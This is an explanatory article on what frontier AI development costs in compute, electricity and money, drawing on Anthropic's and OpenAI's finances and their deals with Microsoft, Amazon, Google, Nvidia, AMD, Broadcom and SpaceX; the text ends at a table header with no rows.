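# Money, energy and talent as limits on frontier AI development, and how alliances with large technology firms are changing them

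## What does it take to build a frontier AI model?

A frontier model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Building one takes money, specialised chips, electricity and skilled people, and a shortage of any of these can hold the work back. Since 2019, young AI companies have obtained much of what they lack through alliances with large technology firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia. These firms invest in the AI companies and sell them chips or computing power. Several also resell the AI companies' models while competing with them.

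### Compute and its units

Compute means computing power for AI. The term refers to both the chips in operation and the number of calculations they perform, so compute is measured in more than one unit.

The unit of computation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic operation on a chip, such as one multiplication. Recent frontier models take around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, training one of these models would take about 400 million years.

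The usual unit for measuring chips' computing power is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia processor that performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. A newer chip with two and a half times the computing power of an H100 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

Data centres, the buildings that house the chips, are measured by their power capacity in gigawatts. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. It is a rate of energy use, so a site that runs at one gigawatt for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour of energy.

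Power is a useful proxy for compute, but the amount of compute per gigawatt changes over time. OpenAI has disclosed that it used about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, converts these figures in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) to about 103,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the second. Each gigawatt therefore supported about half a million H100-equivalents in 2023 and about 0.9 million two years later, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

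### From experiments to daily use

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025. Newer models have long overtaken it, but it is still a good example of what a frontier model requires because outsiders have estimated most of its training costs.

Work on a model starts well before the training run that produces it. Developers collect text, images and code, clean them and remove duplicates, which takes a good deal of human labour. Researchers also run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. xAI's own spending on this stage is not part of the Grok 4 estimate, but figures exist for three other companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what each spent on compute for research and development with the cost of its final training runs. The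 final runs took 9.6% of the money at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. Each dollar of final training therefore came with something like three to nine dollars of other research compute. (In FLOP the gap is probably narrower, since experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does.)

The main training run begins with pre-training. A model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers pass billions or trillions of examples through it, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers then refine the model in post-training, using specialised data and rewards for good answers. Post-training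 needs less compute than pre-training but much more human labour, though artificial data has begun to replace some of that labour.

Training Grok 4 took around 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would have taken a single H100 at full speed some 16,000 years. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, or about 100 days of continuous work for 100,000 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, the equipment around it roughly doubles that, cooling and power conversion add another fifth, and the average draw is about three quarters of the peak. At that rate, the training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as a one-gigawatt site uses in 13 days. At rental prices of about $2 per chip-hour, the training cost about $490 million, of which electricity at 8 to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour would make up only $25 million to $62 million. These figures rely on xAI's rather vague public statements,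 so the true ones could differ a good deal.

Inference means running the finished model to answer users or do tasks. Ostrovsky estimates that one reply takes only around 100 trillion calculations, so training Grok 4 used as much compute as about five trillion replies. But inference continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model, and some uses take far more compute than a chat. In August 2026, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026; Nvidia's financial years run ahead of the calendar), Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, estimated that an AI agent working through a task needs 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person using a model directly. Huang was selling the chips, but it is undisputed that agents need more compute, since they read more, reason for longer and write more.

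Experiments, training and inference can usually run on the same chips, so they compete for compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool, and at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. When a company has too little compute, it has to ration customers' usage or slow its research. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes.

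### From money to a working data centre

A company that can afford AI chips also needs a specialised building to power and cool them. A standard Nvidia cabinet, or rack, of the Blackwell generation holds 72 AI chips, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a conventional data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat efficiently, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water, which releases it outdoors.

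Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which needs about as much electricity as Seattle, covers 875 acres and costs $32 billion. Around 3,000 people were working there in July 2025, and construction takes about two years. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, where it trained Grok 4, in only 122 days, relying on mobile gas turbines for most of the power.

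A fairly small number of researchers and engineers design frontier models and keep the huge training runs going, while thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other workers build the data centers.

The companies that supply AI chips and power plant equipment cannot expand as fast as a software company. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, explains why in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it hesitates to build for demand that may not come, because a partly empty chip factory can ruin its owner. Makers of gas turbines had a decade of flat sales before AI companies began asking for many times more turbines.

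### How a bottleneck works

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits output, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, and each needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. Its data centers have room for 90,000 chips, but its grid connection supplies 120 megawatts, enough for 60,000. The company can run only 60,000 chips, the smallest of the three figures, so power is its bottleneck.

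| What the company does | Chips it owns | Chips it can power | Chips it can house | Chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Doubles its chips | 200,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Doubles its power instead | 100,000 | 120,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Then enlarges its halls | 100,000 | 120,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |

Suppose a company has more chips than it can power. Doubling its chips would cost billions of dollars and add no computing capacity. Doubling its power would raise capacity by only half, because its data center halls would fill up. If it also had larger halls, the number of chips would become the limit.

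AI companies can partly work around shortages. A company short of power can replace old chips with ones that do more per watt, and a company short of chips can look for methods that need fewer calculations or rent capacity at short notice for a higher price. But shortages still limit growth. In August 2026 Nvidia's customers had plans that would have doubled its sales in the next financial year, but the company forecast growth of about 70% because it could not get enough supplies. IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that in November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, named silicon wafers, substrates and advanced packaging among the components it was trying to secure, and said land, power and buildings were also critical. She added that many AI laboratories and smaller cloud companies were growing faster than their finances could support. The bottleneck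 can therefore differ between companies. One with weak credit may lack money while a richer one waits for memory chips or a grid connection.

### The price of one gigawatt

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to a May 2026 estimate by Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The one gigawatt covers only the computing equipment, not cooling.

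Epoch AI spreads upfront costs over the life of the assets, including the cost of capital, so that it can add them to yearly costs. A dollar spent on servers and networking counts as 24 cents a year, and a dollar spent on buildings as 13 cents, since buildings last longer. On this basis, the whole site costs $8.5 billion a year, of which servers account for 60%, or about $5.1 billion. The total rises to about $13 billion a year if the chips stay useful for three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

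Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total, under the model's assumptions (8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, equipment in use 71% of the time, and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads). A fully equipped site left idle by a lack of power would still incur more than $7 billion a year in capital costs. This is why AI companies will pay well above the normal price to get electricity sooner, and why power can be scarce even though it is a small part of the budget.

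Huang gave much higher totals of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and $60 billion a year later. Most of the difference from Epoch AI's figure comes from the chip generation. Epoch AI priced a site full of Blackwell servers. Nvidia says it earns about $25 billion per gigawatt from those, and it expects about $40 billion from Vera Rubin, the generation it began shipping in August 2026. That accounts for $15 billion of the $22 billion gap. The remaining $7 billion is harder to explain. Foxconn, a large electronics manufacturer, also assumes Vera Rubin but estimates a total of no more than $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

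Some published prices per gigawatt differ only because they are based on different measures of power. Epoch AI earlier estimated the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, since some of a facility's power does not reach the servers. A higher price per gigawatt also does not necessarily make compute more expensive. Nvidia advertises 30 times as much output per megawatt from Vera Rubin as from the previous generation. This is Nvidia's own figure, but even a small fraction of that gain would outweigh the higher price.

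### The companies involved

OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading independent AI companies, rent most of the hardware they use. Other frontier developers belong to larger firms: Google DeepMind to Google, Meta Superintelligence Labs to Meta, and SpaceXAI to SpaceX. These labs can use their parent companies' data centres, but have to share them with the parents' other businesses.

Most of the renting goes through hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Meta is also large enough to count as one. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, often called neoclouds, include CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to end 2026 with 8 GW of capacity, up from about 3 GW a year earlier.

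Nvidia is the dominant chip maker, and AMD is its smaller rival. Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, with Broadcom, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. These companies mostly design chips and leave the manufacturing to TSMC. Three other firms supply most of the fast memory the chips need.

Many of these firms have several roles. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and offer competing AI products. SpaceX, which builds Grok, rents part of its data centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

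## How much does a frontier AI company spend, and where does the money come from?

Anthropic published its accounts because it was about to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires first filing a prospectus, called an S-1, with the market regulator. It filed the S-1 in late October 2026, added third-quarter results on 2 November and set a price range on 10 November. OpenAI is still private and publishes no accounts, so its figures come from leaks and from what it tells investors. Google, Meta and SpaceX each publish accounts for the whole group, of which the AI lab is only one part.

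### Anthropic's income and costs

The figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The figures for the third quarter and for other operating costs are calculated by subtraction from the reported numbers.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
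|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 9.86 |
| All other operating costs | 0.97 | 8.03 | 7.66 |
| Operating result | −2.14 | −0.69 | −0.57 |
| Net result | −12.97 | −80.75 | −23.29 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while its compute bill was nearly four times as high. Of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute, at most $2.38 billion, or 27%, went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took up to $640 million more. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not publish this split, so these figures are upper and lower limits worked out from its accounting lines.

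Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After also paying for marketing and cloud companies' fees for reselling Claude, it kept 66 cents. A shortage of compute probably helped keep serving costs low, since customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply.

On these figures, Anthropic could make a large profit if it stopped training new models, but probably not for long, because customers move to better ones. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September 2026 and stalled after the weaker reception of GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models had lost ground to OpenAI's. Spending on research compute is therefore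 closer to a running cost than to an optional investment.

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, but lost $567 million in the third. Revenue rose 47% between the two quarters. Compute costs rose faster, from 48% of revenue to 58%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Puts SpaceX In Spotlight*. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), the company attributed the loss to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations and to $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones.

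Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term compute matters more for the future, because it made up about half of the quarter's compute bill and Anthropic expects to use even more of it in the near term. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand had outgrown what it had booked.

### Why most of the $80.7 billion loss cost no cash

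Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue, but $72.4 billion of that was a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion and may exchange the loan for 1% of the company. If the company's value then rises to $300 billion, that 1% is worth $3 billion. The company records the note as a debt, so its recorded debt rises from $1 billion to $3 billion, and it books the $2 billion difference as a loss even though no cash has left the company. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears, and the other shareholders own a slightly smaller part of the company.

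This charge grew as Anthropic's valuation rose, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $94.3 billion, which made up most of the company's $104 billion net loss. Another $10.4 billion came mainly from the way Anthropic accounts for financing agreements with its partners. The operating loss was only $1.3 billion, and other items reduced the net loss by about $2 billion.

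Anthropic's investors record gains when its valuation rises. Amazon booked a gain of $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly on its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's operating result and cash balance therefore give a much better indication than its net loss of whether it can pay its bills.

### OpenAI

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.9 billion. The net loss was larger, at $60.4 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors attributes the difference to the same kind of revaluation as at Anthropic. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, which sells compute to OpenAI and owns part of the company.

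OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, Statsenko reports in *Выручка OpenAI в III квартале достигла $10 млрд* (2026).

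Anthropic reported an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion for the same quarter. Companies choose what to leave out of an adjusted result (Anthropic leaves out stock-based pay, for example), so the two figures may not be strictly comparable, but different definitions are unlikely to explain a gap of more than $13 billion.

The two companies also count revenue differently. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic apparently counts some sales through cloud platforms in full, while OpenAI counts certain sales only after the platform has taken its cut. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's marketing costs and partner fees together were about a fifth of its revenue. Subtracting a fifth from its third-quarter revenue would leave about $13.6 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's revenue was almost three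 times Anthropic's.

OpenAI's losses are larger partly because most of its users pay nothing. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but only around 100 million have a paid subscription, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). OpenAI has started to sell advertising, and its ad revenue recently reached a pace of $3 billion a year. At Anthropic, whose growth comes largely from businesses, free access accounted for at most 7% of compute spending in the first half of 2026.

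At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. OpenAI is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027.

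### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Outsiders cannot tell how much Google and Meta spend on their frontier models, because the AI labs share chips with the rest of each company. Epoch AI could therefore only estimate that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. OpenAI's 1.74 million falls in the middle of that range.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta both publish their capital expenditure, meaning what they spend on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Alphabet plans to spend about 2,000 billion Swedish kronor (roughly $200 billion) in 2026 and Meta about 1,400 billion (roughly $140 billion), according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026).

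Anthropic mostly rents its compute, so its bill covers one year's use, whereas Alphabet's much larger sums buy equipment that lasts for several years. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of such equipment at 13 to 24 cents per dollar of purchase price, so $200 billion of purchases costs about $26 billion to $48 billion per year of use. The top of that range is about what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Google also has equipment from earlier years, but it needs much of its capacity for other products and for cloud customers.

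SpaceX's accounts combine its rockets, satellites, Grok models and data centres, and it rents out part of the data centres' capacity. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. Its competitor Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity Anthropic has ordered is available. Those payments will cover a good part of the cost of SpaceX's data centres.

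### How compute spending grows, and how it compares with staff costs

Compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You (2026) in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, an annual pace of almost $40 billion, or about 90 times the 2023 total.

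Anthropic's revenue grew even faster. In 2023 it took in only $41 million and spent more than ten dollars on compute for every dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026 it spent 58 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI grew more slowly from a larger base, and the $50 billion it planned to spend in 2026 is still more than Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate.

Growth in spending is only a rough guide to growth in compute. Newer chips do more calculations per dollar, so capacity can grow faster than spending. But short-term contracts have the opposite effect, and Anthropic relied on them heavily in its latest quarter.

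Compute also costs much more than staff. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that the company had spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. The compute estimate was close to the $7.3 billion that Anthropic later reported.

Staff costs are easier to separate at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $180 million on compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $192 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Compute cost 3.8 times as much as staff at MiniMax and 2.7 times as much at Z.ai.

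Anthropic's prospectus gives a rough upper limit on its staff costs. The company's operating costs in the first half of 2026 were $17 billion, including $8.95 billion for compute and $3.2 billion for marketing and partner fees. That leaves $4.8 billion for staff, offices, legal costs and everything else. Even if all of that went to employees, compute cost nearly twice as much as staff.

### Where the money comes from

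The table lists Anthropic's main sources of money in order of size. It assumes the $141.1 billion the company had raised by the end of September includes everything Amazon and Google had invested.

| Source | Billions of dollars | When |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors other than Amazon and Google | about 100 | Up to September 2026 |
| Public share offering | 81 | November 2026 |
| Technology firms as investors | 67 | 41 from Amazon and Google before the offering, 26 agreed alongside it |
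| Customers | 38 | 2023 to September 2026 |

Customers come last because most of their money arrived recently, but their payments recur and have grown very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, was $81 billion at the end of October. At that pace, customers would pay as much in a year as the public offering raised.

Anthropic charges most customers based on how much they use its models. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), about 250 customers had each paid at least $10 million over the previous year, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of revenue in the first six months of the year came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

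Some of this income is insecure. Many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their use at any time, while Anthropic must pay for most of its compute for years. The company also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These customers probably include other AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers.

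**Private rounds.** In a private round, a company sells new shares, or notes that can become shares, to selected investors. Anthropic raised $95 billion this way in the first three quarters of 2026, and OpenAI raised $122 billion. Anthropic's largest round brought in $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led it, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*.

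OpenAI found it harder to raise money later in the year. It first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then reduced its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. By 6 November it had received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). That valuation was still almost 50% higher than in March. Investors had become more worried about the cost of data centres, but they were still funding AI companies.

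**Technology firms.** Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion. They have promised up to $35 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. OpenAI's backers also include its suppliers. In February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, while Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia thus accounted for almost three quarters of the $110 billion in funding that OpenAI announced that month.

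On 10 November Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares in a public offering at $70 to $78 each, for up to $64.4 billion. As part of the offering, its seven founders each intended to sell about $250 million of their own shares, and that money would not go to the company. Nvidia, Google, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, TSMC and the memory maker Micron agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

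At the top of that range, Anthropic would have been worth $1.02 trillion counting only the shares that would exist after the sale, or $1.4 trillion counting also the shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. The final offering was larger than planned and raised $81 billion. The share price soon fell below the offer price, but by early December was 45% above it.

By the end of September, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used about $9 billion of its investors' money, compared with $38 billion of revenue since 2023. Very roughly, customers had paid for four fifths of its spending.

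OpenAI depends far more on investors. Revenue of $105 billion in 2027 would be triple the year before, which implies that it expects about $35 billion in 2026. It will also use up $45 billion of cash that year, so investors are paying for more than half of its spending. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would last about three years at $45 billion a year.

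Anthropic sold more shares despite its large reserve because it has promised to spend much more than it holds. By 10 November its purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027. Revenue at October's pace of $81 billion a year would cover that sum but leave only about $10 billion for everything else. Anthropic's other operating costs were more than $5 billion in the third quarter alone, excluding the donation charge. Unless its revenue keeps growing, it will have to start spending its reserve.

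## What do AI companies and large technology firms give each other?

### The first partnerships

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, then a small research laboratory that had started as a non-profit. In return, Microsoft became the only company that could supply OpenAI's technology to businesses, and OpenAI had to run its work on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft went on to invest more than $13 billion, and OpenAI agreed to pay it a share of revenue, reportedly 20%.

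OpenAI needed computing power years before it had enough customers to pay for it, and Microsoft had data centres and cash. Because OpenAI could only use Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the money it spent on cloud computing went back to its investor.

Amazon and Google made similar deals with Anthropic in 2023. They agreed to invest a combined $6 billion, and Anthropic spent much of it on their cloud services, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. So Anthropic had two large suppliers while OpenAI still had one.

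A cloud company can afford to pay more than an ordinary investor for shares in an AI company. Suppose it invests $1 billion in an AI company, which spends $800 million of that on the investor's cloud. If the service costs $500 million to provide, the cloud company earns $300 million on the sale, so its shares cost it a net $700 million. This advantage shrinks when computing power is scarce, because the cloud company could sell that capacity to somebody else.

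### How the partnerships multiplied

OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could supply, so it turned to Microsoft's competitors. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project with Oracle, SoftBank and the Emirati investment firm MGX.

After almost a year of difficult negotiations, OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in October 2025. OpenAI's commercial arm had capped investors' profits and owed anything above the cap to the original non-profit. It dropped the cap and became a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit received 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

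By then OpenAI had signed up several other suppliers. Oracle was to provide 4.5 GW of data centres for more than $300 billion over about five years. In September and October 2025 OpenAI also announced plans to use 10 GW of Nvidia's chips, 6 GW of AMD's and 10 GW of chips that it would design with Broadcom. These figures partly overlap, since a data centre that Oracle builds may house some of these chips. The Nvidia plan was only a letter of intent, under which Nvidia might invest up to $100 billion as the capacity came into use. In February 2026 Nvidia committed $30 billion.

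In the same month that Amazon committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, Index.vn reports. Amazon's cloud also became the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses.

But Microsoft still had exclusive rights to much of what OpenAI sold. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, complained in an April memo that this kept OpenAI from reaching businesses that used other clouds. Later that month the two companies changed their terms again. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, although Microsoft remains its main provider and normally gets new products first (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

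Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue at the same rate through 2030, up to an undisclosed total, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. These payments no longer depend on technical progress. Under the October 2025 terms, they would have stopped once a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that outperforms humans at most valuable work.

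Anthropic added suppliers just as quickly. In October 2025 it ordered up to a million of Google's TPUs, which would give it more than a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. In November, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure services, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

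Anthropic then signed larger deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom in April 2026, and one with SpaceX in May. It has also signed contracts with neoclouds and former cryptocurrency miners, which already have land and grid connections and can often deliver sooner than the big clouds. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom now all have deals with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the companies trade

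**Shares for cloud purchases.** In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones. In return, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, at least four times Amazon's maximum investment under the deal. The deal covers several generations of Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips, according to Index.vn. Amazon therefore gained shares, revenue and a demanding customer for its alternative to Nvidia's chips.

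In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, in return for chip orders. They cover up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it deploys AMD's chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, the full package would be worth $96 billion. The warrants work as a discount that AMD pays in shares. OpenAI can sell the shares to help pay for the chips, while AMD's other shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

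AMD committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing capacity that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can pay Broadcom partly with its own securities, by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to cover lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

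Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's contract with Google began in April 2026, and as of November it required Anthropic to spend at least $121.3 billion by July 2033. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of services, it would still owe Google the other $21.3 billion. This lets the supplier build data centres without bearing all the risk that demand will fall short.

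Anthropic bears that risk instead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that buying too little compute would send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

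In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival SpaceX, the maker of Grok, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. The capacity is at SpaceX's Colossus sites. Anthropic has since expanded the arrangement several times, raising its maximum value from $45 billion in May to $120.5 billion in October.

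SpaceX has reported that one unnamed customer paid it $5.03 billion in the third quarter, or 34.5% of its revenue. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recounts that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. If that is right, about half of Anthropic's compute bill that quarter went to SpaceX, a direct competitor.

### Selling models through the clouds

A business that already uses Amazon's cloud can add Claude to its account through a service called Bedrock. Amazon bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. More than 100,000 customers were using Claude through Bedrock by April 2026.

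Anthropic made 11% of its sales through Amazon and Google in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The 2025 sales through Amazon and Google came to $2.16 billion, and Reuters calculates that the two companies kept about $351 million of it, or 16%. At the end of 2025, cloud partners were also responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

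Sales through Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's fees to resellers were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Sales through the three clouds were about $7.8 billion, so if nearly all the fees went to them, they kept about 35 cents per dollar of these sales, twice the 2025 rate. The true rate may be lower, since other resellers also receive fees.

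Resale would probably be worthwhile for Anthropic even if the clouds kept 35 cents of each dollar. Serving customers costs it about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on average, so it would keep about half. In its prospectus, Anthropic presents the arrangement as an advantage because the clouds' sales teams can reach businesses on a scale that one company could hardly match. Dresser's complaint about the limits on OpenAI's sales supports this, since OpenAI wanted access to its partner's competitors even though it has the better-known product.

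### The largest contracts

The table compares contracts worth at least $40 billion whose main terms are known. The Anthropic figures are from its October and November 2026 filings, as Tom's Hardware and others reported them, and the capacities are from a May statement that the investor GIC published. The OpenAI figures date from each deal's announcement.

| Buyer and supplier | Billions of dollars | Gigawatts, if announced | Term | Can the buyer leave early? |
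|---|---|---|---|---|
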